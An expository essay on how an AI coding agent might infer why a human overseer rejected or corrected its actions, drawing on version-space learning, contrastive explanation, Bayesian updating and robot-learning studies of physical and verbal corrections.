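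According to Mitchell's chapter, enough further examples would eventually empty the list and expose the error. Here, that would take an accepted change to the shared folder, which this agent no longer proposes. In other settings, the list can empty quickly. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of an AI textbook, describes a learner that predicts which articles a person will read and can be left with no rules after one out-of-pattern choice. *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) documents an Edinburgh reconstruction of Winston's program. When that program meets contradictory evidence, it reports the contradiction, tries to revise an earlier choice, and then will "collapse in a heap".

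When the list is empty, the agent can't tell why from the verdicts. In the either-or case, discarding any one of the last three verdicts brings back four candidates, a different four each time. The overseer may have made a mistake in one of those three verdicts, or may have made none and be using a rule the agent can't express.

One fix is to keep every candidate that conflicts with at most one verdict. The true rule would then survive the misclick, but the agent would need more verdicts to reach a single answer. In the five-verdict run without the misclick, four candidates would remain instead of one: "shared folder", "no backup", the two together, and those two plus overwriting. A finer version assigns each candidate a probability instead of keeping or deleting it.

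Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* handles data in which each bad example is only slightly off with a different tolerance, in which the learner also keeps rules that miss some of the data by a small amount. That would suit an overseer who occasionally misreads one detail of a command. But if the agent allows for a misreading of any one of the four features, the accepted backup edit removes one candidate instead of eight. The overseer might have accepted the action after misreading some other feature, so the agent can no longer attribute the acceptance to the backup. A near miss is then no more informative than a complete rewrite. The agent would preserve more of the evidence if it allowed for mistakes only where they are likely, for example in a long command that the overseer approved within a second.

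None of this helps much if the overseer's standards change or two overseers disagree, because no single rule then fits all the verdicts, even if each one is accurate. The agent would do better to keep a separate list of possible reasons for each person and give less weight to old verdicts.

### Large rule languages

With 30 features, there are over a billion candidate reasons of the simple "all of these" kind. The specific boundary stays small because it is the set of features that all the rejected actions share, but the general boundary can grow very large. Suppose an agent tracks 40 features, split into 20 pairs. The overseer rejects an action that has all 40, then accepts 20 others, each lacking a different pair. Every surviving candidate must include at least one feature from each pair. There are 2²⁰ ways to choose one from each, so the general boundary has more than a million members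 after only 21 verdicts.

Rules about relations between objects are harder still. *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* (VanLehn, 1989) describes Sierra, a program that learned procedures from examples and often took 30 hours or more to process a few negative examples. Most of that time went to updating the general boundary. VanLehn encoded the comparisons in the slowest step as strings of bits, which cut the same calculations to a minute or two. The search still grows exponentially in the worst case because the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time.

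Haussler proved that finding the single simplest rule, meaning the shortest list of conditions that fits the examples, is also NP-hard. But a learner can come close by repeatedly adding whichever condition excludes the most remaining negative examples. The resulting list is longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of negative examples.

Hirsh (1992), in *Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces*, removed the bottleneck by keeping the specific boundary and replacing the general one with a plain list of the negative examples. For the coding agent, that means remembering which features all the rejected actions share and which actions the overseer accepted. Two quick tests then replace the general boundary:

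- A new action is unacceptable if it has every feature that all the rejected actions share.
- It is acceptable if some accepted action had all of the shared features that the new one has.

If neither test applies, the surviving candidates lead to different verdicts. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh et al., 1997) does without both boundaries and only checks whether any rule in the language fits a given set of verdicts. The agent can suppose that the overseer accepts the new action and check whether any rule still fits, then suppose a rejection and check again. If only one of the two verdicts leaves a rule that fits, the agent can predict that verdict. This works even for languages in which the boundaries would be infinite.

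### Acting while the candidates disagree

After the first rejection and the accepted backup edit, eight candidates remain, and all of them include "no backup". They give the same verdict on nine of the 16 possible actions: the eight that leave everything backed up are acceptable, and the original command is unacceptable. Their verdicts differ on the other seven. If the overseer had accepted the complete rewrite instead, the agent would know only about the two actions it had already seen judged.

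When all the candidate rules agree, the agent can be as confident in their answer as if it had found the true rule, because the true rule is one of them. This holds only if the verdicts were right and the language can express the true rule. The language could not express the either-or overseer's rule, and four candidates agreed on the wrong answer.

Where the candidate reasons disagree, Mitchell's chapter suggests a majority vote, with the margin as a measure of confidence. If every candidate was equally likely at the start, the share that forbid an action is the probability that it is unacceptable. For example, one of the eight candidates forbids deleting a private file after asking its owner when there is no backup, so the vote favors going ahead by seven to one. Whether that margin is good enough depends on the file's value, since a one-in-eight chance of an unacceptable deletion seems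 too high for a file nobody can recreate but low enough for a temporary log.

The agent could ask the overseer, but often it can instead choose an action that every candidate allows. All eight candidates allow any action that leaves a backup, so the agent can copy the private file before deleting it, without knowing whether the overseer would have minded a deletion with no copy. Backups take little effort, and a careful colleague would probably do the same. But the agent would keep making them indefinitely, because an overseer who accepts a deletion with a backup doesn't show whether the backup was necessary.

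## Which alternative the overseer had in mind

When overseers reject an action, they often have an alternative in mind, such as a safer version of the command or the way the agent handled a similar file last week. The agent needs to know which alternative, because people tend to mention how the rejected action differs from it and leave out what the two have in common.

Philosophers call this *contrastive explanation*. "Why P?" is usually short for "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the *foil*, is something that didn't. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who reportedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking presumably wanted to know why he robbed them at all.

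### The Difference Condition

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses a famine in India. A farmer there may blame the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. The lack of reserves may explain why India had one when other countries with a drought did not.

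Lipton's rule for such cases is the Difference Condition. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. The lack of reserves meets this condition only if the other countries had reserves.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, had proposed a looser test, under which an explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. In Lipton's counterexample, Smith and Jones both have syphilis, but only Smith develops paresis, a late complication of the disease. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis and could not have caused Jones's, so it passes Lewis's test. But it doesn't explain why Smith got paresis and Jones didn't, since Jones had syphilis too.

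An agent could make the same mistake. If an overseer rejects one overwrite and accepts another, the lack of a backup doesn't explain the difference when neither file had one.

### Three questions about one rejection

Suppose the overseer rejected the settings change because they object to overwriting shared files that have no backup. They then accept the same change with a backup. Last week, they also let the agent overwrite a private scratch file that had no backup.

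| Question | Foil | Answer | Lesson if the agent stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the overseer reject this command rather than accept it? | Accepting the command | The folder is shared and there is no backup | Back up shared files before overwriting them |
| Why did the overseer reject this command but accept the replacement? | The same overwrite with a backup | There is no backup | Back up every file, even private scratch files |
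| Why did the overseer reject this command when a similar one passed last week? | Overwriting a private file with no backup | The folder is shared | Never overwrite anything in the shared folder |

All three answers are correct, but the last two each leave out half of the reason. The agent can't learn that the folder matters from the replacement, which is in the same folder, or that the backup matters from last week's action, which also had no backup. It needs both comparisons to get the whole reason.

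The same thing happens when the overseer comments. Someone who remembers last week's scratch file might say "that folder is shared", and someone thinking of the safer command might say "you didn't keep a copy". An agent that took either comment as the complete reason would draw too broad a lesson, even though the comment is true.

### The same example as a causal model

A structural causal model makes these answers easier to check. It consists of variables and equations that determine some of them from others. For overwriting files, four yes-or-no variables will do: *shared*, *backup*, *asked* and *rejected*. The overseer's rule gives the equation

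rejected = shared and not backup

A feature helps cause a verdict if changing it would reverse the verdict, either alone or as a necessary part of a larger change. One formal version of the Difference Condition then says that a feature explains why the overseer rejected one action and accepted another if:

- its value in the rejected action helped cause the rejection;
- its value in the accepted action helped cause the acceptance; and
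- the two values differ.

A full answer includes every feature that meets all three conditions.

In the rejected command, *shared* is yes, *backup* is no and *asked* is no. The replacement changes only *backup*, so the explanation is *backup*. The shared folder also helped cause the rejection, since the overseer would have accepted the same command in a private folder, but *shared* has the same value in both actions and so can't explain the difference between them. If the foil is instead last week's scratch file, *backup* has the same value in both actions and the explanation is *shared*.

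The rejected command differs in all three features from a much more cautious one, in which the agent overwrites a private file after making a backup and asking the owner. The overseer would not reject the cautious command if the file were moved to the shared folder, because there is a backup, or if the backup were removed, because the file is private. The overseer would reject it if both changes were made, so both features belong in the answer. *Asked* doesn't, because the overseer's rule ignores it.

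The agent doesn't know the equation for *rejected*, so it can only try one equation for each candidate reason that survives candidate elimination. The model adds a prediction of which part of each surviving reason the overseer would mention for a given foil, which the agent can compare with what the overseer says.

### Finding the foil

A replacement is usually the best evidence of the foil, because it shows something the overseer was willing to accept. But overseers sometimes think of the replacement only after rejecting the original. For example, an overseer may reject a command because they wanted the agent to ask first, then decide while looking at it to add a backup and let it run.

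The original request can suggest that the overseer had a different alternative in mind. If the overseer had asked which entries in the settings file were unused, they probably expected a list. In that case, the agent's mistake was changing the file at all, and making a backup would not have fixed that.

Earlier approvals are useful if the overseer is likely to remember them. An action that a colleague approved, or that the system approved automatically, is a poor guess at what this overseer had in mind. Even a good match from last week is less reliable than an edit of the rejected command. Lipton argues that when people compare two separate cases, they often want to know how one of them would have differed if it had turned out otherwise, and they use the other as a stand-in. Last week's action is a stand-in for an acceptable version of today's, but it may differ from today's action in ways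 the agent never recorded.

With a plain "no", the agent can only ask why the overseer rejected the action rather than accepting it. To answer, it has to imagine what would have been different beforehand if the overseer had accepted. Lipton points out that such backward questions are often vague. For example, if a match had not lit, it is unclear whether someone would still have struck it. Similarly, an overseer might have accepted the settings change if there had been a backup, the folder had been private, or the release had been a week later. Knowing the foil, the specific alternative the overseer had in mind, rules out many of these answers.

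Besch and Gerstenberg had 200 people judge 15 short scenes to test how people guess an unstated foil. In one scene, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The asker could want to know why Sally opened it instead of Frank, why she didn't leave it closed, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. One group chose what the asker meant. A second group judged what could happen next, a third judged which alternative was closest to what happened, and a fourth judged what could have happened instead.

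The guesses about the asker's meaning correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82). The correlation was 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. An agent could likewise estimate which alternatives look likely now that it has seen the rejection, instead of relying on what it expected beforehand. The participants had an advantage, though, because the researchers told them to assume that the asker knew the same facts they did. An overseer may know things the agent doesn't, such as a colleague's deadline.

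Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. In people, judgments of what else could have happened explained 67% of the variation in foil choices. GPT-5.2's own judgments explained 37% of the variation in its choices, and those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B explained 3%. Newer models may be more consistent. These figures measure only how well each model's choices fit its own judgments, so a consistent model could still pick the wrong foil.

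### What a stated cause implies

Listeners can learn more from an explanation than it states. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, start from an established pattern in how people explain outcomes. People tend to mention the unusual cause when an outcome needs two causes together, and more often mention the usual one when either cause would have been enough.

In the first experiment, some participants watched two billiard balls pass through blockers, one of which let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. The others saw two employees set off a motion detector in an office after the boss had told one of them to stay away. In each setting, some participants learned that the outcome needed both causes, and others learned that either was enough. Participants chose an explanation themselves, then read one from a fictional participant, such as "the motion detector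 went off because Billy entered the office". They then rated whether that person had cited the unusual cause or the usual one, on a scale where 100 meant they were certain it was the unusual one.

The 154 people in the final sample gave an average rating of 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough. Nobody told them which cause was unusual, so they inferred it from which one the speaker mentioned.

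The second experiment, with 143 people in the final sample, reversed the problem. Participants knew which cause was unusual and had to infer whether the outcome needed both causes. Their average confidence that it needed both was 74 out of 100 after the speaker cited the unusual cause and 27 after the speaker cited the usual one.

Kirfel and colleagues show that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, predicts the first of these numbers well. When participants chose explanations themselves, 87% cited the unusual cause if the outcome needed both and 33% did so if either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, then

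P(both needed, given the unusual cause) = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 as the probability that either cause was enough after the speaker cites the usual cause, but that is the value for the *unusual* cause. The correct value is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. The participants' average of 27 was therefore more cautious than the formula implies.

If overseers talk about their reasons in the same way, a comment could help an agent decide between "and" and "or", which can take a long time with verdicts alone. Suppose the agent rarely makes backups and rarely works in shared folders. An overseer who says "That folder is shared" is mentioning the unusual feature, so they probably object to the combination of a shared folder and no backup. If they say "There's no backup", which is true of most of the agent's work, it is more likely that a missing backup is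 enough for a rejection. But the participants knew there were only two causes and two ways to combine them. An overseer might also mention the backup because it is the only thing they care about.

Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, tested a harder problem, in which 298 participants tried to work out the hidden rule of a game. The game had four urns, each containing colored and plain balls. A player won by drawing colored balls from both urn A and urn D, or by drawing a colored ball from urn C. All participants saw the same ten draws, which covered only four of the 16 possible combinations, and then predicted the result of all 16.

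One group saw only the draws and results. Another also read the cause that people would naturally cite for each result, according to two models of human judgment. A third instead read a different cause that had also contributed to the result but that people would be less likely to cite. The regression results, converted to percentages, imply that a typical participant predicted about 75% of outcomes correctly from the draws alone, 81% with the natural explanations and 69% with the others.

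A true explanation can leave a listener worse off than no explanation if it isn't the one people expect a speaker to give. This could be a problem for approval tools that make overseers pick a reason from a fixed menu. If the menu lacks the reason they would have given, overseers may pick another that is true but misleading.

### How the contrast affects learning

The foil also affects what people learn from examples. Besch and Gerstenberg describe a 2017 study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which people explained why items belonged to a category. Their explanations implicitly compared the category with an alternative, and that alternative influenced how well they learned the concepts and applied them elsewhere. In *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, people's ratings of which factor was the prime cause of a physical event depended on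 which situation they compared the event with.

In *The role of contrast in category learning*, Altenhof and Lupyan (2025) ran a related experiment with 223 students. They arranged unfamiliar shapes in a circle according to similarity and divided the circle into four categories, A, B, C and D, so each category had two neighbors. Some students learned to tell A from B and C from D, while others learned to tell A from D and B from C. All the students learned all four categories, but they practiced telling each category from only one of its neighbors.

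The students later matched shapes to names without feedback. When they chose a wrong name, it was about 15 percentage points more likely to come from the neighboring category they hadn't practiced against than from the one they had. They were also better at picking the right shape for a name when the wrong option came from the category they had practiced against. That advantage was smaller for less typical shapes, which the training had left out. The shapes were not evenly spaced in similarity, which complicated a separate test of whether training changed how similar the categories looked.

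An agent that has only compared commands with and without backups may have a similar gap. It would distinguish those two cases well but still be unsure which files are private and which are shared.

Each contrast also directs the search toward one kind of factor. In an example from *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, someone explaining why Alex rather than somebody else ate the cake will look for differences between people, not between foods. An agent that considers only one foil could overlook other kinds of factors, so it should consider more than one foil before settling on a reason.

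### Does every explanation have a foil?

Some philosophers think that every explanation is contrastive, even when the question doesn't mention an alternative. They can cite cases like the famine, where the same event seems to need different explanations until someone states the alternatives. Lewis distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones. In his view, explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, and a person can want that information without comparing the event with anything.

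Part of the disagreement is about what the contrastive view covers. In one defense, the view is about what an explanation can explain, and the person asking need not have an alternative in mind. If so, the agent can always test a possible reason by asking what it would explain and against which alternative. But the agent can't assume that the overseer was thinking of one. Some people reject a command simply because it looks dangerous, before they know what they would prefer.

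Khalifa's *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* connects the contrastive view with research that treats explanations as a way for people to restore their standing after being accused of doing something objectionable. A rejection is a mild accusation of this kind. This suggests that when the agent has no replacement or earlier approval to go on, the default foil is what the overseer would say the agent should have done, which will sometimes be nothing.

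### When a real difference is not the reason

Lipton concedes that there is usually more than one causal difference between what happened and the foil, and he leaves open what a good explanation should then include. This question is harder with overseers because they notice only some of the differences.

Suppose the agent is about to overwrite the shared settings at noon, while colleagues are using them, and the overseer rejects the command because of the timing. That evening, the overseer runs a corrected version that also copies the old file first, as they habitually do. An agent that compares the two commands will notice the backup and conclude that the overseer rejected the first one for lacking it. The missing backup was a real fault, and the overseer might well agree if someone pointed it out, but it wasn't why they rejected the command. The next day, the agent will make a backup and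 try to overwrite the settings at noon again.

A difference can even cause the rejection without being the overseer's reason. Perhaps last week's overwrite passed because the overseer approved it without reading it. The extra attention this week then explains why only the second action was rejected, and satisfies the Difference Condition. But the overseer's attention isn't a feature of the command, so the agent can't learn from it which commands are acceptable.

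The causal model should include both what the command did and what the overseer could see, which the agent can often check. If the approval screen showed the folder's name but not the lines of the script that would have revealed the missing backup, the overseer more likely rejected the command because of the folder.

If the agent still can't tell, it can ask about the foils directly: "Would this have been fine with a backup? Would it have been fine in a private folder?" These questions are easier to answer than "Why did you reject this?" because the overseer doesn't have to guess which comparison the agent has in mind. A yes to both would mean that the overseer objects only to the combination. A no to both probably means that the agent has missed something, such as the time of day, or that either feature alone is enough for a rejection.

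## Reading a correction as evidence of what the overseer wants

Candidate elimination rules out every possible reason that doesn't fit a verdict. But overseers sometimes misread a command or accept a second-best fix, so it can rule out the true reason. A method that allows for this treats a correction as the overseer's choice and estimates how likely that choice would be under each reason. Reasons that make the choice likely become more probable, and the others become less probable but are not ruled out.

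Suppose the overseer stops the agent from overwriting the shared settings file, makes a backup, and then lets the command run. For simplicity, the agent considers only three possible reasons for the stop: there was no backup, the folder was shared, or the agent hadn't asked anyone. Its *priors*, the probabilities it gives these reasons before the correction, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They could come from what this overseer has objected to in the past.

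The agent then estimates a *likelihood* for each reason, which is the probability of this response if that reason were the true one. An overseer who objects to the missing backup will usually add one, so that likelihood is 0.8. An overseer who objects to the shared folder would more often move the file, and one who wanted the agent to ask first would more often message the colleagues, so those likelihoods are both 0.1. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products, so that the new probabilities, the *posteriors*, add up to 1.

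| Possible reason | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Shared folder | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Not asked | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.45 | 1 |

The second and third reasons remain possible here, whereas strict elimination would have ruled them out. An overseer who dislikes changes to the shared folder might still accept one that has a backup when in a hurry. If the same overseer later rejects a change that has a backup, "shared folder" can become more likely again.

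"Shared folder" is still one and a half times as likely as "not asked", as it was at the start, because the correction was equally probable under both reasons. A correction changes the relative odds of two reasons only if it is more probable under one than the other.

The result also depends on how well the agent knows the overseer. Some people make a backup before they run anything, whatever their objection. For them, the likelihoods might be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, which would give posteriors of 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, so the same correction is much weaker evidence. The available options matter too. If the approval screen has a "back up first" button and no easy way to move the file, more people will press the button even if the folder is what bothers them.

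### Robot arms that learn from a push

Roboticists developed a way to estimate these likelihoods for robot arms that people correct by hand. Such an arm typically gives way when someone pushes it and then returns to its planned path, as if the push had been an accident. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong goal.

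In their model, the person has a reward in mind that scores each possible path. It is a weighted sum of features:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

For an arm carrying coffee, the features might be how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is. The robot knows the features but not the weights, which represent how much the person cares about each one. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person wants. It assumes that people tend to choose corrections that raise the reward a lot for little effort:

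likelihood of the new path ∝ exp(reward of the new path − λ × distance²)

The distance is how far the new path departs from the old one, λ is how much people mind the effort, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Because of the exponential, if the effort is the same, one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The robot then looks for the weights that best explain the push. After several approximations, this comes down to one line for each feature:

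new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the new path − feature on the old path)

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. If the person's path stays closer to the table than the robot's did, the robot gives more weight to closeness to the table. The effort term drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights.

This shortcut is fast enough to use while the arm is moving, but it keeps only one best guess for the weights. It also compares the new path only with the old one and ignores what else the person could have done. In a simulation simple enough for a fuller calculation, the shortcut did slightly worse, with a normalized lost reward of 0.62 compared with 0.55 for the fuller calculation.

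Losey and colleagues then asked ten people to correct a real robot arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or passing it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time correcting the robot when it learned from their corrections than when it gave way and then returned to its plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1, and the other robot at 1.7. But they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes made it seem to "fall into another mode".

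### When a correction changes several things

People often change more than they mean to when they push a robot arm. Suppose someone presses the arm toward the table and accidentally tips the cup. Closeness to the table rises by 0.4 and uprightness falls by 0.1. If α is 0.5, the weight on closeness goes up by 0.2 and the weight on uprightness goes down by 0.05, so the robot now gives slightly less priority to keeping the coffee from spilling.

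Losey and colleagues tried to fix this by updating only the feature that changed most. In this example, the robot would learn about the table and ignore the tilt. Twelve people taught the arm with both rules. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

| Updating one feature at a time, compared with updating all | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
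|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | no significant difference | better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | better | better |
| Height above the table on the final learned path | **worse** | better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer | fewer |

The rule that assumes a single change protected the cup's angle, which was right from the start, but the robot learned the height less accurately, even though height was the only thing wrong. Perhaps some pushes meant to lower the cup turned it more than they lowered it, so the robot treated them as corrections to the angle and learned nothing from them about height. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule helps more as tasks get more complex, though they tested it with only two features that people could correct.

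Participants thought the robot better understood what they meant when it updated one feature at a time, and they felt less need to undo its mistakes. They knew which rule it was using, and this may have affected their ratings and how they pushed. People did not use significantly more force or time with one rule than with the other.

A coding agent could use the same rule, but it would need a sensible way to measure change. If an overseer adds one line that makes a backup and reformats forty others, the formatting changed most by line count. The robot avoided this problem because the researchers put its features on a common scale. A coding agent could use its priors instead.

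### Corrections that belong together

If the agent simply applied Bayes' rule again, a second correction like the first would raise the probability of "no backup" from 0.89 to 0.98. That calculation assumes the two corrections are independent given the reason, which they often aren't. An overseer who adds backups out of habit will do it every time, so seeing ten backups is hardly more informative than seeing one.

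An agent can also infer the wrong reason if it interprets connected corrections separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves that arm toward the correct place but squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that considers only the first push will conclude that the person doesn't care about the bag.

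Li and colleagues had the robot score the whole sequence of pushes. For each set of weights, the robot adds up the rewards of all the paths along the way, counting earlier paths less, and subtracts the effort of all the pushes. It then compares this total with the best total possible with the same number of pushes. A first push that squeezes the bag is now consistent with wanting to protect the groceries, because every way of moving the bag with one hand disturbs it a little.

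Nine people corrected the arms five times each, and the robot had to identify which of three sets of weights was right. It succeeded 82% of the time when it used the whole sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated each push separately. Guessing would have succeeded 33% of the time. In an easier simulation with one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, since a person could fix everything by the end.

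Edits to code can have the same structure. An overseer might delete the agent's backup step, test the rest of the command, and then add a backup step that writes to a different disk. After the first edit, the overseer seems to object to backups. An agent would do better to wait until the overseer has finished editing before inferring what the overseer wants.

### When the true reason is not on the list

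Bayes' rule only compares the reasons the agent has thought of. Suppose the overseer objects to the timing, which isn't one of the three. They reject the command at noon, while colleagues are using the settings, and run it unchanged in the evening. This would be very unlikely under any of the three reasons, so the agent might give each a likelihood of 0.02. Because the likelihoods are equal, the posteriors are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent still believes that the backup is the most likely problem.

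The three reasons together gave the overseer's response a probability of 0.45 in the backup example, but only 0.02 here. This low total is a warning sign that all the reasons fit badly. Bayes' rule divides by the total, so an agent that looks only at the posteriors will miss the warning.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave robots a way to notice this. They used a likelihood much like the earlier one, with cost in place of reward and an extra number, β:

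likelihood of the correction ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The robot assumes that people push at random if β is zero and that their corrections are nearly perfect if β is very large. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot infer it from the person's behavior along with the weights. In one of their examples, a person keeps pushing a cup toward the table, but the robot's features don't include distance to the table. No set of weights explains the pushes well, so the inferred β is low for all of them. The robot can then treat the correction as one its features can't explain and avoid changing its weights much.

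A low β could also mean that the person is clumsy, and the robot can't tell from one push which explanation is right. The distinction may not matter much at first for a coding agent, because it should probably ask the overseer in either case.

Bobu and colleagues point out a more basic limit, which is that a person may want something that isn't on the list but make a correction that something on the list explains quite well. For example, an overseer might care about timing but also add a backup out of habit. Longer lists make this worse, because some feature is more likely to fit by accident. The agent would then need many varied corrections to find that no single reason explained them all.

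Another approach doesn't need a list of features named beforehand. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a neural network to score paths directly. Their system makes slightly altered versions of the path the person showed and trains the network to score the person's version higher than the altered ones. This works for demonstrations and rankings as well as corrections. But the network gives only a score, without a reason, so an overseer can't easily check whether it learned about the backup or the time of day.

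### Changing the situation and keeping the action

Pulling a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from a cup beside the laptop and makes its path longer. The person could have wanted any of these. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, proposed keeping the arm's motion fixed and letting the person rearrange the objects until that motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the arm's speed and path length can't be the reason for the correction, because neither has changed.

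Ngui and colleagues tested this in a scene where the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When trained on corrections to the arm, all the models learned to avoid the area where both objects had been. When trained on edits that moved the laptop away, one model, which used a hand-built description of where each object was relative to the robot's hand, learned to avoid the laptop itself. Two more flexible models learned to avoid too large an area, and an older method failed to link the problem to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues created the edits themselves and have not yet tested how other people would use the method.

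Other people might edit a scene for different reasons. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at different stages of learning and asked how they would help. Some wanted to make the task easier, including one person who watched a cleaning robot that had to avoid vases and said there should be fewer vases. If that person removed a vase, a system like the one Ngui and colleagues built might infer that the robot should stay away from vases in general, even though the person only wanted it to practice in a simpler room.

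An overseer who rejects a coding agent's command in a shared folder could let it run unchanged on a private copy of the folder. This near miss changes only the situation. It shows that the command is acceptable when nobody else depends on the files, which an edit to the command could not have shown. Something about the shared folder must therefore be at least part of the reason for the rejection.

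### What a correction in words implies

A spoken correction can teach an agent about more than the mistake being corrected. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, give the example of a robot that has just wiped something off a table and is told by its teacher, "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly". The robot doesn't yet know what almonds are or what "gently" means.

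Appelgren and Lascarides use the theory of *discourse coherence*, which studies how each thing a person says connects with what came before. A coherent correction must be about the latest action and deny something about it. If the teacher is also telling the truth, the robot can infer that it just wiped almonds, since a remark about almonds would otherwise be irrelevant. It can also infer that it was too rough or too fast, since there would otherwise be nothing to correct, and that it should wipe almonds gently and slowly in future. The robot therefore gets an example of what almonds look like and one of what "gently and slowly" does not look like.

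Shorter corrections are consistent with more rules. Suppose the robot has acted on a red square and the teacher says "no, do it quickly". The teacher may want the robot to act quickly on red things, on squares, or only on red squares. The correction supports all three rules. The robot scores each rule by the share of the evidence that supports it. If the robot later acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", the score for the rule about red things falls.

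Appelgren and Lascarides tested the idea with a simulated teacher and an abstract version of the task, in which the robot had to choose the right speed, energy and direction for colored shapes. They counted how many times the teacher corrected each agent over 100 situations and averaged the counts across five runs.

| Agent | Teacher always states the full rule | Teacher states half the rules only in part |
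|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 16 | 31 |
| Learns only from "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Uses corrections but ignores "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Uses everything | 5 | 11 |

The agent made about five fewer mistakes in both conditions when it used the content of corrections. Learning from "yes" also helped, because a correction mostly shows the agent how not to act. But the simulated teacher never lied or changed the subject, and Appelgren and Lascarides built the inferences about coherence into the agent by hand.

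A coding agent can make similar inferences. If it overwrites a file and the overseer says "no, back up shared configs first", the agent learns that the file counts as a shared config, even if the folder's name didn't suggest it. If the agent had already run a backup, the correction would seem to make no sense. The backup may have failed, or the overseer may not have seen it, and the agent should find out which before it changes its behavior.

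### Praise, commands and descriptions

People don't always correct others by saying what was wrong. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a ten-round game. One player, the learner, collected colored shapes without knowing their values. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages after each round. The researchers sorted the messages into three kinds. Some rounds contained more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

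| Kind of feedback | Example | What it refers to | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | what the learner just did | 63% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | a feature | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | another action | 6% |

Teachers mostly described features at first and moved to plain praise or criticism as the learners improved. Commands were rare, probably because the best route was hard to put into words. Commands may be more common in software work, where the overseer can simply type the right one.

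Sumers and colleagues built artificial learners that could use all three kinds. The simplest one rates how positive or negative a message is, identifies the features the message refers to, and adjusts their weights to match. It lowers the weights of everything it just collected after "not a good move", but only the weight of yellow after "yellow is bad".

A second version, the "pragmatic" learner, also makes two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a teacher just saying "pink circles" as a recommendation, and it assumes that features the teacher doesn't mention aren't worth pursuing. A third learner is a small neural network trained on the human games.

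The researchers then paired 148 new people with these learners. The simple learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic learner 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their own scores. In a separate test, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% when it learned only from descriptive messages, 50.4% from evaluative ones and 31.7% from imperative ones.

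An agent interpreting rejections should be careful with the second assumption. In the game, teachers had good reason to mention whatever was valuable, but an overseer who says "there's no backup" may also care about the shared folder. The neural network also handled negative descriptions badly because they were rare in its training data, and a stated reason for a rejection is usually a negative description.

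### Rewards and punishments as messages

Plain approval and disapproval are harder to interpret than they look. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues found that people mostly don't teach with a simple reward-maximizing learner in mind, though psychologists have often assumed they do. Such a learner treats each approval as a reward and each rejection as a punishment, and acts to collect as much reward as possible.

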